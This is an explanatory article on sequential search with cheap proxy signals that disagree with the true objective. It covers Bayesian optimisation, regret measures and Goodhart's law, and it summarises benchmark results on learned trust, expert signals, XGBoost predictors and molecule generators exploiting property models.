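# Optimising against biased proxy feedback: how cheap signals that disagree with the true objective affect sequential search

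## Searching with a cheap signal that differs from the goal

Chemists, engineers and machine-learning researchers often have to find the best of many designs when each proper test takes hours or costs a lot of money. To run fewer tests, they use a quicker or less expensive proxy signal, such as an expert's rating, a rough simulation or a prediction from old data. A proxy signal is related to but different from the true objective, which is the quantity the searcher wants to maximise, so the designs with the highest scores may not be the best. Researchers study how much such a biased signal helps a search and when it is better to ignore it.

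Suppose a chemist has 300 candidate recipes for a reaction, laboratory time for 30 runs, and a computer model that scores every recipe without any laboratory work. Thirty runs picked at random have a one-in-ten chance of including the best recipe. Running the 30 highest-scoring recipes will include it only if the model ranks it in the top tenth. The chemist could also ignore the scores and use each result to choose the next run, or try to combine the two approaches. Nearly all the experiments in *In-Context Black-Box Optimization with Unreliable Feedback* (Blumer, Martinelli and Kaski, 2026) use this set-up, with 300 candidates, 30 tests, and a signal value for every candidate from the start.

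### How Bayesian optimisation chooses the next test

Bayesian optimisation is a common search method that updates a probabilistic model of the objective after each test and uses it to choose the next one. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) recommends it for objectives that take minutes or hours to evaluate and have fewer than 20 continuous inputs. The model is usually a Gaussian process, though *Information-theoretic Bayesian Optimization* (2025) also lists random forests and Bayesian neural networks as popular choices.

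A Gaussian process treats the unknown true values of all the designs as jointly normal quantities, which means that any handful of them together follow a bell-shaped distribution. Before the first test every design typically has the same expected value, zero by convention. A covariance function, or kernel, fixes how strongly the values of two designs move together. Similar designs get a high covariance, so a good result for one raises the prediction for its neighbours. Once some tests have given a list of results y, the predicted value μ(x) and the variance σ²(x) of any design x are

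μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here K holds the covariances among the tested designs, k(x) holds the covariances between x and each tested design, s² is the variance of the measurement noise and I is the identity matrix. The prediction is a weighted sum of the results so far, with most of the weight usually on designs similar to x. The variance is k(x, x) before any test and shrinks as tests accumulate near x. For a given kernel, it depends only on where the tests were, not on their results y.

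For example, suppose every recipe starts with expected value 0 and variance 1, and a noise-free test of one recipe gives 2. A close variant, whose covariance with the tested recipe is 0.8, now has a predicted value of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, or a standard deviation of 0.6. A very different recipe, with covariance 0.1, has a predicted value of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.995, so it is about as uncertain as before the test.

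An acquisition function turns the predicted value and the uncertainty into a single score for each candidate, and the candidate with the highest score gets the next test. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, analysed a simple and widely known one, the upper confidence bound:

next test = the design x with the largest μ(x) + √β · σ(x)

The weight √β sets how much uncertainty counts in a design's favour. With a weight of 2, the close variant scores 1.6 + 1.2 = 2.8 and the very different recipe scores about 2.2, so the chemist stays near the good result. With a weight of 4.1, the scores are about 4.1 and 4.3, so the chemist tests the very different recipe. The formula of Srinivas and colleagues gives this larger weight for the first test in a pool of 300, if one accepts a 10% chance that their guarantee fails. The weight grows to 5.5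 by the thirtieth test.

Both terms are necessary. Srinivas and colleagues point out that a search using only predicted value is too greedy and tends to get stuck on a minor peak, while a search using only uncertainty uses its tests to map the whole space, including poor regions. After each test, the optimiser adds the result to y, recomputes μ and σ for every candidate, and picks again until the budget runs out.

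The searcher can add a proxy signal to this loop by giving it to the model as another input, or by multiplying the acquisition scores by it so that candidates with higher signal values rank higher. Another method, called multi-fidelity optimisation, treats each query to the signal's source as a test that uses fewer resources, and represents that test and its resource use separately in the model. Fidelity is how closely a source reproduces the true objective. With any of these methods, an error in the signal can change which design the searcher next tests on the true objective.

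### Keeping score with regret

Regret measures how far a search falls short on the true objective. Srinivas and colleagues define the instantaneous regret of a test as the gap between the best possible value and the true value of the design tested. Cumulative regret is the sum of these gaps over the search. Simple regret is the gap between the best possible value and the best value found so far. If the best recipe in the pool yields 10 and four runs yield 6, 4, 9 and 7, the cumulative regret is 4 + 6 + 1 + 3 = 14 and the simple regret after the fourth run is 1.

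Cumulative regret fits problems where every test has real consequences, such as showing an advertisement to a customer. The chemist will keep only the best recipe, so she cares about simple regret. A bound on cumulative regret also limits simple regret, because the best test is at least as good as the average test. Here, the simple regret can be no more than 14 / 4 = 3.5. Theorems about cumulative regret are therefore useful to the chemist too. Srinivas and colleagues proved that, for several common kernels, the average regret of upper-confidence-bound search shrinks towards zero as tests accumulate, if the objective is as smooth as the model assumes.

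Studies define cumulative regret differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. Blumer and colleagues divide the simple regret at each step by the gap between the best value in the pool and the best starting observation, then sum those fractions. If the chemist began with a recipe that yields 5, the four runs above give 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.0. Here the poor second run merely fails to reduce the regret, which stays at 0.8, whereas it adds more than any other run to the sum of 14.

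*Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources* (Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues, 2023) separates simple regret from inference regret. Simple regret is measured on the best design the search tested on the true objective. Inference regret is measured on the design the final model predicts to be best, which may never have been tested that way. A biased signal that has influenced the model can therefore lead to a poor final recommendation even when the search tested a good design.

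Researchers can't calculate regret during a real search because they don't know the best possible value. Benchmarks therefore use objectives whose best value is known, so that researchers can compare the same search with and without the signal. Mikkola and colleagues made this comparison on a standard test function with six inputs, using a cheap source that took one fifth as much of the budget per query as a true test. When the source was a biased version of the objective, the search that used it converged faster than a search with true tests only. When they replaced the source with an unrelated function, the search that used it never reached as low a regret as the search that ignored it, on average over 100 repetitions. They suspect that it used too much of its budget determining that the source was irrelevant.

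### What an error does to the ranking

A signal can be wrong in many ways, and the size of its error is a poor guide to how much it harms the search. To create a wide range of bad signals for their experiments, Blumer and colleagues added a constant to every score, added random noise (in one version, noise that grows with distance from the region where a source is most accurate), added a smooth error that neighbouring designs share, and raised or lowered scores around a few points. In the worst case, they replaced the signal with an unrelated function of the same spread, which looks just as plausible as the original.

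For a search, it matters most how each of these changes the order of the designs. The table uses invented numbers to show ten designs, from worst to best, and the scores that three faulty sources might give them.

| Design | True value | Constant shift | Random noise | Systematic bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
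| F | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| G | 7 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| H | 8 | 11 | 6 | 9 |
| I | 9 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| J | 10 | 13 | 9 | 7 |
| Correlation with true value, all ten | | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Correlation with true value, best four | | 1.00 | 0.71 | −1.00 |
| True value of the top-scoring design | | 10 | 9 | 7 |

The shifted signal has the largest errors in the table, 3 on every design, yet it ranks the designs perfectly. Pooling its scores with true measurements as though they were the same quantity could still do harm, but a single true test with little noise is enough to measure the shift and remove it.

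Random noise makes the ranking less accurate. Design I scores highest and is nearly the best, and running the three highest scorers would find the best design, J. If the source can give fresh readings of the same design, averaging them brings the estimate closer to the true value. If each design has only one fixed score, averaging isn't possible, but a model that assumes similar designs have similar values will still smooth out much of the noise, because the errors of neighbouring designs are unrelated.

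Systematic bias is error that repeated queries do not average out. The biased signal in the table has the same overall correlation as the noisy one, 0.88, and ranks the six worst designs correctly, but it reverses the order of the best four. It puts G first, so the chemist would have to try three other designs before reaching J. Such signals arise easily. Blumer and colleagues give the example of a reaction model that leaves out a competing side reaction that becomes important only in part of the design space. Smoothing does not help, because neighbouring designs share the error and a smooth error looks just like a real trend.

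The searcher needs rank agreement among the best designs, meaning that the signal and the true objective put them in roughly the same order. A high overall correlation can hide poor agreement among these designs, because it mostly reflects mediocre designs that nobody would choose. When Blumer and colleagues made a cheap version of a test function less and less accurate, the main change was in how it ranked designs, and at the largest mismatch the methods that relied heavily on it ended up in poor regions. Some methods instead require a bias bound, a limit known before the search on how far the signal can differ from the true objective.

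### Goodhart's law, with 1,000 candidates

So far we have treated the signal's quality as fixed, but choosing designs by a signal also changes how informative it is among those that remain. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

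*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes two mechanisms that matter for a search over designs. "Regressional" Goodhart requires only an imperfect correlation between signal and goal. In "extremal" Goodhart, optimisation pushes the search into a range where the old correlation no longer exists. The paper likens the difference to that between interpolation and extrapolation.

The regressional kind is easy to work out in full. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The signal has the same distribution, and its correlation with the true value is r = 0.5. This is a fairly weak signal. If two candidates are drawn at random, the better one has the higher signal two times in three.

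With a perfect signal, the searcher would get the best of the 1,000 candidates. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the expected largest of n normal values, (0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which is 3.24 for n = 1,000. With the real signal, the top-scoring candidate has an expected *score* of 3.24. Its expected true value is r times that, or 1.62, because for jointly normal quantities the best prediction of the true value is the score multiplied by the correlation r. The other 1.62 of the expected score is error.

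Suppose the searcher can run ten true tests. If the ten candidates are picked at random, their expected best value is 1.54; Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists this figure and exact values for other sample sizes. Ten candidates picked by score do much better. Using the integral for each rank in a normal sample from Cook's (2022) *Order statistics for normal distributions*, the ten highest scores average about 2.6, so the true values of these candidates average about 1.3. Those true values have a standard deviation of about 0.88, so the best of the ten should lie 1.54 × 0.88, or about 1.35, above their average. This gives an expected best value of about 2.68.

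| Strategy | Expected true value | Simple regret |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect signal, take the top candidate | 3.24 | 0 |
| Signal with r = 0.5, take the top candidate untested | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Signal with r = 0.5, test the ten highest scorers, keep the best | 2.68 | 0.56 |
| No signal, test ten at random, keep the best | 1.54 | 1.70 |

A mediocre signal with no tests thus gives a slightly better result than ten tests with no signal. Using both closes most of the gap to the best candidate. Even a signal with r = 0.2 would raise the result of ten tests from 1.5 to about 2.0. At r = 0 the ten highest scorers are a random sample, and in this model a positively correlated signal cannot make the choice of tests worse than chance.

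In a large pool, the candidate with the highest score is seldom the best one. Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, notes that thousands of American men are taller than the average professional basketball player but do not play professionally, although height helps. *Why the tails come apart* explains this with a scatter plot, where two correlated quantities form an ellipse. Because the ellipse is rounded, its rightmost point (the highest score) sits below its highest point (the best true value). In Gwern's simulations, a pool of 193 candidates needs a correlation of about 0.92 for an even chance that the same candidate ranks first on both score and true value. Gwern also warns against reading too much into this, since the expected true value of the top scorer keeps rising as the pool grows. I think Gwern's warning is right for anyone who needs a good design but not necessarily the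 best one.

The 1,000-candidate result is a mild case of Goodhart's law. The correlation between the signal and the goal is 0.5 over the whole pool but only about 0.18 among the top 1% by score, because those candidates have nearly the same score and differ mostly in their errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that when the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, this correlation approaches zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case "benign" because the goal keeps rising even as the signal becomes less informative.

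Majka and El-Mhamdi also allow the error to depend on the goal. For jointly normal quantities, once selection is strict, the expected true value grows in proportion to the score threshold, with slope

(Var G + Cov) / (Var G + Var E + 2 Cov)

where G is the goal, E the error and Cov their covariance. The slope is positive as long as Var G + Cov is positive. They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees this, because a covariance can never exceed the larger of the two variances in size. If goal and error are independent the covariance is zero and the slope is positive however large the error is. That covers the example, where a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an independent error with three times the variance of the goal.

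This favourable result depends on two assumptions. One is that the errors are normally distributed, so very large ones are very rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse a case where the goal is bounded between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, which has a heavier tail than a normal distribution. Beyond a certain threshold, stricter selection no longer raises the expected true value. With still heavier tails, stricter selection can lower it.

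The other assumption is that the correlation holds among the top scorers as well as in the bulk of the pool. Suppose the computer model leaves out a side reaction that affects ten of the 1,000 recipes. The reaction lowers their true values by one standard deviation, and the model scores them seven standard deviations too high. The overall correlation drops from 0.50 to about 0.35, which still looks usable. But the ten affected recipes now fill the top ten places, and the best of them has an expected true value of only 0.54. The chemist would have done better to ignore the model and pick ten recipes at random, because the best of those has an expected true value of 1.54.

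*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that for general-purpose AI, the breaking point can't be located in advance, because the tail of the error is unknown when the goal is hard to measure. The chemist is better off because laboratory runs can measure the goal, though at some expense. If the benign model were right, the ten highest scorers would average about 1.3 standard deviations above the pool mean. With the flawed model, they average 1 standard deviation below it, and three or four laboratory runs would normally be enough to tell the difference.

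## An expert who sees only one input

A signal can mislead a search even when its source makes no mistakes, because the source may not see everything that matters. Suppose the chemist asks a colleague to rate two catalysts. Catalyst A yields 10 in a hot reactor and 0 in a cold one, and catalyst B yields 6 in either. The colleague knows both catalysts well but doesn't know which temperature the chemist will use, so she rates each by its average yield.

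| | Hot reactor | Cold reactor | Colleague's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Catalyst B | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Both averages are correct, and they favour B. B would be a good choice if nobody could control the temperature, but the chemist can, and the best recipe is A in a hot reactor.

The colleague's rating is a marginalised signal, which means the objective averaged over the inputs that the source cannot see. If v stands for the inputs the source sees and h for the hidden ones, the signal is

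u(v) = E[f(v, h)]

where E averages over the possible values of h. Researchers usually estimate it by drawing many random values of h and averaging the results. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online book on interpretable machine learning, describes the same calculation as a way to show how one input affects the output of a complicated model. InterpretML's *Partial Dependence Plot*, a page of software documentation, warns that such plots can mislead when a model has many interactions. Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other, as the effect of the catalyst depends on the temperature here.

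The rating also depends on how common the source thinks each hidden setting is. If the colleague believed that three in four reactors run hot, she would rate A at 7.5 and recommend it, even though the yields would be the same as before.

Suppose a pool of 300 candidates contains 75 copies of each combination in the table. A chemist who follows the ratings spends all 30 tests on catalyst B and ends with a yield of 6. A chemist who picks at random has a one-in-four chance of hitting the best combination with each test, and about a 94% chance of having found it after ten. Following the ratings is therefore much worse than picking at random for finding the best recipe, even though their correlation with the true yield is slightly positive, at 0.14. A positive correlation was enough to make the signal better than chance when the quantities were jointly normal, but it isn't enough here. The chemist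 won't discover the problem by measuring true yields either, at least if she tests only where the signal is high, because every test of catalyst B yields the 6 that the colleague predicted.

### When the average is a safe guide

The trouble disappears if the objective is a sum of separate effects. Suppose that a cold reactor costs 4 units of yield with either catalyst, so that A yields 10 or 6 and B yields 7 or 3. The averages are 8 and 5, and A is better by 3 at both temperatures. In general, if f(v, h) = g(v) + k(h), then

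u(v) = g(v) + E[k(h)]

The last term is the same for every design, so it only adds a constant. The signal ranks the values of v perfectly, and the best v does not depend on the hidden inputs.

The source can still rank whole designs wrongly, because it has no information about h. A marginalised signal is the best prediction of the objective that anyone could make from v alone (in the sense of the smallest average squared error). It follows that its correlation with the objective is

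r = √(Var u / Var f)

provided the candidates come from the same distribution that the source averages over. This can never be negative. If two inputs contribute separately and equally to the objective, an expert who sees one of them provides a signal with r = 0.71. With three such inputs, r is 0.58. Both are stronger signals than the one in the 1,000-candidate example, where r was 0.5.

### Thirteen test functions

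Blumer and colleagues tested how much such an expert helps a search. The expert is a formula that takes only the last input of a mathematical test function and returns the function's average over the other inputs, estimated from 2,000 values of those inputs. The benchmark's 13 tasks consist of six functions, each in a two-input and a three-input version, and a seventh function with three inputs only. Every run starts with one observation and a pool of 300 random candidates, and allows 30 slightly noisy tests. Blumer and colleagues ran each task 100 times with new pools, and gave every method the same pools and starting points.

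The optimiser always has access to the first two inputs. In a two-input task these are the only inputs, so the expert's input is also available to the optimiser. In a three-input task the expert sees the third input, which is hidden from the optimiser. Two candidates with almost identical values for the first two inputs may then give very different results, and only the signal can explain why. An experienced technician who judges the quality of a raw material by eye, when nobody has recorded it, would be in a similar position. Three-input tasks make up more than half of the total, and in them the signal adds information that the optimiser could not get from its own inputs, however many tests it ran.

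The main comparison covers several ways of using the signal:

- The optimiser can ignore it. Blumer and colleagues used a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, which they had trained in advance to search functions drawn from Gaussian processes.
- It can follow the signal greedily, testing candidates from the highest score down and taking no notice of the results.
- It can treat the signal as one more input, alongside the ordinary ones.
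- It can reweight the acquisition function, multiplying each candidate's acquisition score by a factor that grows with the signal and matters less after every test. Blumer and colleagues did this with the upper confidence bound and with expected improvement, which scores a candidate by how far it is likely to beat the best result so far.
- It can learn how far to trust the signal, by comparing it with the test results during the search. Their own method, called FICBO, does this after training on artificial tasks with good and bad sources.

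FICBO has two versions, which differ in their training tasks. In the "additive" version, the training sources see different inputs from those the optimiser sees, and in the "mixture" version, they give the wrong weight to the factors behind the objective.

The table gives the average cumulative regret over the 13 tasks. A search that never improved on its starting point would score about 30.

| Use of the signal | Mean cumulative regret | Standard deviation |
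|---|---|---|
| Learned trust (mixture) | 2.55 | 3.03 |
| Learned trust (additive) | 3.26 | 3.32 |
| Followed greedily | 3.68 | 4.39 |
| Reweighting, upper confidence bound | 4.97 | 4.85 |
| Reweighting, expected improvement | 5.47 | 4.99 |
| Added as an input | 6.00 | 4.82 |
| Ignored | 8.46 | 5.94 |
| Random search | 12.16 | 6.75 |

Every way of using the signal beat ignoring it. Without the signal, an average of 28% of the initial gap to the best candidate remained over the course of a search. Greedy following reduced this to 12%, and the better version of learned trust reduced it to 8.5%.

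For every method that uses the signal, the standard deviation is at least 80% of the mean, so a single run is very weak evidence about which of them is better. The averages are more reliable than this spread suggests, because all the methods faced the same pools. I would still not make much of the difference between 3.26 and 3.68, but I would take the difference between either of them and 8.46 seriously.

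Good early choices also lower cumulative regret. A greedy searcher can use the signal to choose a promising first test, whereas an optimiser without the signal starts with one observation and must explore. The chemist would want to know how far apart the methods were after the thirtieth test, which the figures don't show.

To keep the comparison fair, Blumer and colleagues ran the reweighting methods on the same kind of pretrained network as the other methods, rather than on the Gaussian process normally used with acquisition functions. Both reweighting methods improved when they were run on a classical Gaussian process, refitted after every test. FICBO was still the best, but by a smaller margin, so some of its lead in the table comes from the weaker model used for the reweighting methods.

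They also tried more elaborate statistical models, but none did as well as greedy following. The best, with a regret of 4.84, treats the signal as a rescaled reading of the objective whose noise varies from design to design. Another fits separate Gaussian processes to the signal and the test results, then weights them by how well each predicts the order of the results. It had a regret of 5.74. A third, which estimates how closely the signal and the objective move together, had a regret of 8.01, barely better than the network that did not use the signal. All of these methods model the signal as a function of the inputs available to the optimiser. In the three-input tasks, the signal depends on none of those inputs and looks like noise, which probably partly explains the poor scores.

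### Why following the expert worked so well

Greedy following can beat several methods that use the results of earlier evaluations, even though it ignores those results. The thirty highest-scoring candidates are the tenth of the pool with the most promising values of the last input, and their other inputs are random. Greedy following therefore chooses the last input from the start and samples the rest at random, which is efficient if the expert is right about that input.

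Sphere, the simplest test function, adds up the squares of its inputs and is best where they are all zero. The expert's thirty favourites include the best of the 300 candidates about 97% of the time with two inputs and about 65% with three. Thirty random picks would include it 10% of the time.

The formulas of the other functions show that most are equally favourable to the expert, so the result should generalise to those.

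| Function | Tasks | How the inputs combine | Expert's favourite value of the last input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere, Rastrigin, Schwefel | 6 | Sum of identical one-input terms | Correct |
| Levy | 2 | Sum of unequal one-input terms | Correct |
| Ackley | 2 | Not a sum, but each input is best at 0 whatever the others are | Correct |
| Hartmann | 1 | Inputs interact | About 0.845, against a true best of 0.853 |
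| Rosenbrock | 2 | Inputs interact | About 0.35 in the two-input version, against a true best of 1 |

In 11 of the 13 tasks, the expert's advice is at or very near the best value of its input. Eight of the tasks are sums of separate effects, so a marginalised signal always identifies the best value of its own input. Ackley is not a sum, but the expert is still correct because the best value of its input is the same whatever the other inputs are. Hartmann's inputs do interact, yet the expert comes within 0.01 of the best value on an input that runs from 0 to 1.

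Rosenbrock is the exception. Its good designs lie along a curved valley, so the best value of the last input depends on the others. Even so, the mistake does little harm in the two-input version. With the last input at 0.35, a good choice of the first input brings the function's raw sum down to about 0.17, compared with a best possible value of 0 and a value of 3,609 at the worst corner of the domain.

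None of these 11 tasks closely resembles the catalyst example, where the best design belongs to an option with a poor average. The two-input Rosenbrock function is only a mild version of it. The experiment is good evidence that a search can benefit from an expert with a narrow but accurate view, but it is weak evidence about problems with strong interactions, which are common in chemistry. I expect greedy following would rank much lower if the benchmark contained more of these problems.

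An expert can also be right about one input without being helpful. On Levy, the last input has much less influence than the others. It accounts for only about 4% of the variance in the two-input version and 2% in the three-input version, so the correlation between signal and objective is about 0.20 and 0.14 respectively. The catalyst ratings also have a correlation of about 0.14, but correlation alone isn't enough to tell the two signals apart, because the Levy signal favours the best design's value of the last input while the catalyst ratings steer the search away from the best recipe.

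### When the expert decides what to vary

An expert's narrow view does more damage if it limits where the optimiser can search. In the experiments above, the signal affected which candidates the optimiser tested, but all 300 were available. *Expert-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Protein Design* (2026) gives a simulated expert more control over the search. Only six of the test function's 200 inputs affect its output. The expert names the inputs it considers relevant, and the optimiser searches only those.

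A search guided by a strong expert, who recognises each relevant input with probability 0.9 and wrongly names each irrelevant one with probability 0.01, came second only to a search given the six relevant inputs. A weak expert, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, would on average name about one of the six relevant inputs and 19 irrelevant ones. A search that queried the weak expert only once did worse than random search, because it searched only a part of the space that contained no good design. Querying this expert 16 times during the search reduced the regret from 3.20 to 2.68. Repeated queries made little difference with the strong expert.

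This test is harsher than the one with 13 functions, and the weak expert is wrong about many inputs, not just ignorant of them. It still suggests that a searcher should be more careful when using incomplete advice to rule out designs than when using it to decide which to test first.

### Adding a fake peak

Blumer and colleagues also made the one-input expert wrong on purpose. For each run they picked a random value c of the expert's input and added a bump to the signal there:

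corrupted signal = u(v) + 1.1 · y* · exp(−0.5 · |v − c|)

Here y* is the highest objective value observed among all the points sampled for that task, and v runs from −5 to 5. The bump falls to half its height about 1.4 units from c. Its position is unrelated to the objective, and it is usually tall enough to make the region around c look better than the real optimum.

On the two-input Sphere function, for example, the bump becomes the highest point of the signal for roughly three out of four positions of c. If c lies halfway between the optimum and the edge, the thirty highest-scoring candidates are all well away from the optimum, and the best candidate is not among them. A greedy searcher would try all thirty because it cannot react to disappointing results.

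Blumer and colleagues report very similar results for the methods that do react, FICBO and the reweighting methods, with slightly better final designs from FICBO. With the honest expert, FICBO's mixture version had about half the regret of the reweighting methods, so the fake peak removed most of the advantage of learned trust. One likely reason is that reweighting reduces the signal's influence after every test, whether the signal is good or bad, which wastes a good signal but limits the damage from a bad one. The fake peak was also usually taller than the local distortions in FICBO's training tasks. Those were at most 1 high, on a scale where the objective has a standard deviation of 1, while the fake peak on the two-input Sphere function is about 1.7 high.

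## A predictor fitted to too little data

In the fake-peak experiment, researchers deliberately added an error to the signal. Similar fake peaks appear by accident when the signal comes from a statistical model fitted to a few dozen or a few hundred past measurements. Such a model may lack an important input, like the colleague who rated catalysts without knowing the temperature. It may also be too simple for the objective or have to extrapolate to designs unlike any in its data.

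The last two problems often occur together. Suppose the chemist has run a reaction at 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 °C and obtained yields of 15, 24, 31, 36 and 39%. The yield peaks at 90 °C and then falls, but she has no data above 80 °C. She fits a straight line to her five results.

| Temperature (°C) | Predicted yield (%) | True yield (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 17 | 15 |
| 60 | 29 | 31 |
| 80 | 41 | 39 |
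| 90 | 47 | 40 |
| 110 | 59 | 36 |
| 150 | 83 | 4 |

Between 40 and 80 °C, the line is never wrong by more than 2 percentage points, and its correlation with the measured yields is 0.98. But if the reactor can go up to 150 °C, the line is highest there, where the true yield is only 4%.

When a search maximises a prediction, a recipe scored too high moves up the list, and the chemist may run it. A recipe scored too low stays far down the list, which matters only if it was one of the best. The errors among the top scorers are therefore mostly upward, even if the model's errors average zero over the whole pool.

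For example, suppose a pool contains 100 types of recipe that all yield 50%, and the model's errors for the different types are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest predicted yield would be about 62.5%, and with a million types it would be about 74%. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but the wider search selects a larger error.

Fresh readings can average out random noise, which also inflates the top score, but not a fitted model's systematic error. That error affects every recipe of the same type, so the chemist might use all 30 runs on the type with the inflated prediction. If each recipe's error were independent, the 30 highest scorers would come from many different types.

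### Ten small trees and 50 points

Blumer and colleagues tested a predictor of this kind on the same 13 functions. They used XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees. A decision tree sorts designs into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions about their inputs, and predicts a single value for each group. XGBoost adds trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects part of the error left by the earlier ones. Blumer and colleagues allowed ten trees with at most three questions in a row, so each tree had at most eight groups. They fitted the trees once, to the exact objective values at about 50 random points, and gave them only the last input of each point.

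The expert in the previous section also used only the last input, so the difference between it and the predictor comes from the small dataset and the crude model. If the 50 points divide evenly among a tree's eight groups, each average uses about six points instead of 2,000, so it depends heavily on the hidden values of those six. The standard error of such an average is about 40% of the standard deviation that the visible input produces on the two-input Sphere function, and almost 60% on the three-input version. A group can therefore get the highest score just because its six points happened to have favourable hidden values.

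A tree with eight equal groups also gives the same score to about 38 of the 300 candidates, which is more than the 30 tests available. Several trees with different groups give somewhat finer scores. Blumer and colleagues mention extrapolation as another source of error, but it probably matters less here, because 50 random points cover the range of a single input fairly well.

The table compares the cumulative regret with the two sources.

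| Use of the signal | Expert with accurate averages | XGBoost expert |
|---|---|---|
| Learned trust (mixture) | 2.55 | 4.33 |
| Learned trust (additive) | 3.26 | 5.18 |
| Reweighting, upper confidence bound | 4.97 | 6.20 |
| Reweighting, expected improvement | 5.47 | 6.48 |
| Separate Gaussian processes, weighted by rank agreement | 5.74 | 6.85 |
| Added as an input | 6.00 | 7.13 |
| Followed greedily | 3.68 | 7.77 |
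| Joint model, signal as a rescaled noisy reading | 4.84 | 8.20 |
| Ignored | 8.46 | 8.46 |
| Joint model, signal as a related task | 8.01 | 9.10 |
| Random search | 12.16 | 12.88 |

The worse predictor hurt greedy following most. Its regret more than doubled, leaving it only slightly better than a search that ignored the signal. Reweighting got only about 1 point worse, and the mixture version of learned trust still had about half the regret of a search without the signal. Even a crude predictor is therefore worth using if the search can adjust when the predictions turn out to be poor.

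The joint models, which describe the signal and the objective with a single Gaussian process, gained very little from this signal. Blumer and colleagues tried five versions, with regrets of 8.20, 8.33, 8.63, 8.77 and 9.10. Three of these are worse than ignoring the signal, in line with the results Mikkola and colleagues got when they tested multi-fidelity methods with a poor source. The differences are too small to rank the five versions confidently, because even the regret of random search, which does not use the signal, differs by 0.72 between the two experiments.

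The 8.46 in the table is also a weak baseline for the joint models, because it comes from a pretrained network. The fairer comparison is with a Gaussian process that ignores the signal. Reweighting worked better on a classical Gaussian process than on the network, so a Gaussian process without the signal may well score below 8.46. If so, the two joint models that narrowly beat the network might also be worse than a Gaussian process that ignores the signal.

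The joint models probably did poorly partly because each starts with 300 signal values and has at most 31 true results by the end of the search. The method that fits separate Gaussian processes has the same data but ended with a regret of 6.85, lower than any joint model's. This is probably because it gives the signal less weight when the signal values and the true results are ordered differently.

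### Molecules with inflated scores

In these experiments, the optimiser could choose only from 300 existing candidates. Drug designers often use a generator instead, a program that proposes new molecules and adjusts itself to raise their scores. The scores usually come from a property model fitted to a limited number of laboratory tests (assays). The review *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* argues that a flawed score does limited damage when researchers use it only to rank finished molecules, and that the risk grows when a generator optimises that score.

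In *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) looked for this effect without making any molecules. They used three public datasets of 667 to 842 molecules, with each molecule labelled active or inactive against a particular protein, and split each dataset at random into two halves with the same share of active molecules. They then fitted three random forests. A random forest is a collection of randomly varied decision trees, and its score for a molecule is the share of trees that classify the molecule as active.

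- The generator maximised the score of the first forest, which Renz and colleagues fitted to one half of the data.
- The second forest, the "model control", used the same half but a different random seed.
- The third forest, the "data control", used the other half.

With all three generators that Renz and colleagues tried, the optimised score rose while the control scores lagged far behind it and sometimes fell, even though the forests were about equally accurate. They concluded that the generators were exploiting peculiarities of one model or of one half of the data. They advised stopping a generator when the control scores stop rising, but the molecules needed for the control can't then be used to fit the model that guides the search.

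Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, replied that the gap could arise without exploitation. They set aside a tenth of each dataset, fitted the three forests to the rest, and compared the scores for the held-out molecules and close chemical variants of them. The forests already disagreed about these ordinary molecules. Among those with the highest optimised scores, the data-control score differed from the optimised score by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one dataset, molecules with an optimised score between 0.5 and 0.6 had a data-control score below 0.2. Anyone who uses such a model to select high-scoring molecules should therefore expect low control scores, even without a generator.

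This explanation is regressional Goodhart, which requires only an imperfect correlation. Renz and colleagues suspected something closer to the extremal kind, in which the search leaves the range where the correlation holds. To decide between the two, Langevin and colleagues calculated the range of control scores that the initial disagreement alone would produce, and found that the generated molecules did not score below it. However, the test is lenient because the range covers 95% of individual molecules, so the average score could drop a long way and stay within it. Langevin and colleagues accept that generators may still exploit biases.

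Langevin and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to small, noisy datasets, which allow many models to have similar accuracy but give their highest scores to different molecules. Of the three datasets, the one with the fewest active molecules has only 40, so each half contains about 20. They then ran the generators in two settings where the forests agreed from the start. In the first, they took 173 molecules from another dataset, kept some for testing, and matched the rest in similar pairs before splitting them, so that the two halves were alike. In the second, they kept one of the original datasets but doubled the number of trees to 200 and required at least three molecules in each leaf. The gap largely disappeared in both settings. Both the data split and the model's flexibility can therefore matter a lot. However, their effects are hard to separate from that of a third change, because the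 generators also started from the held-out molecules instead of a random sample of a large database.

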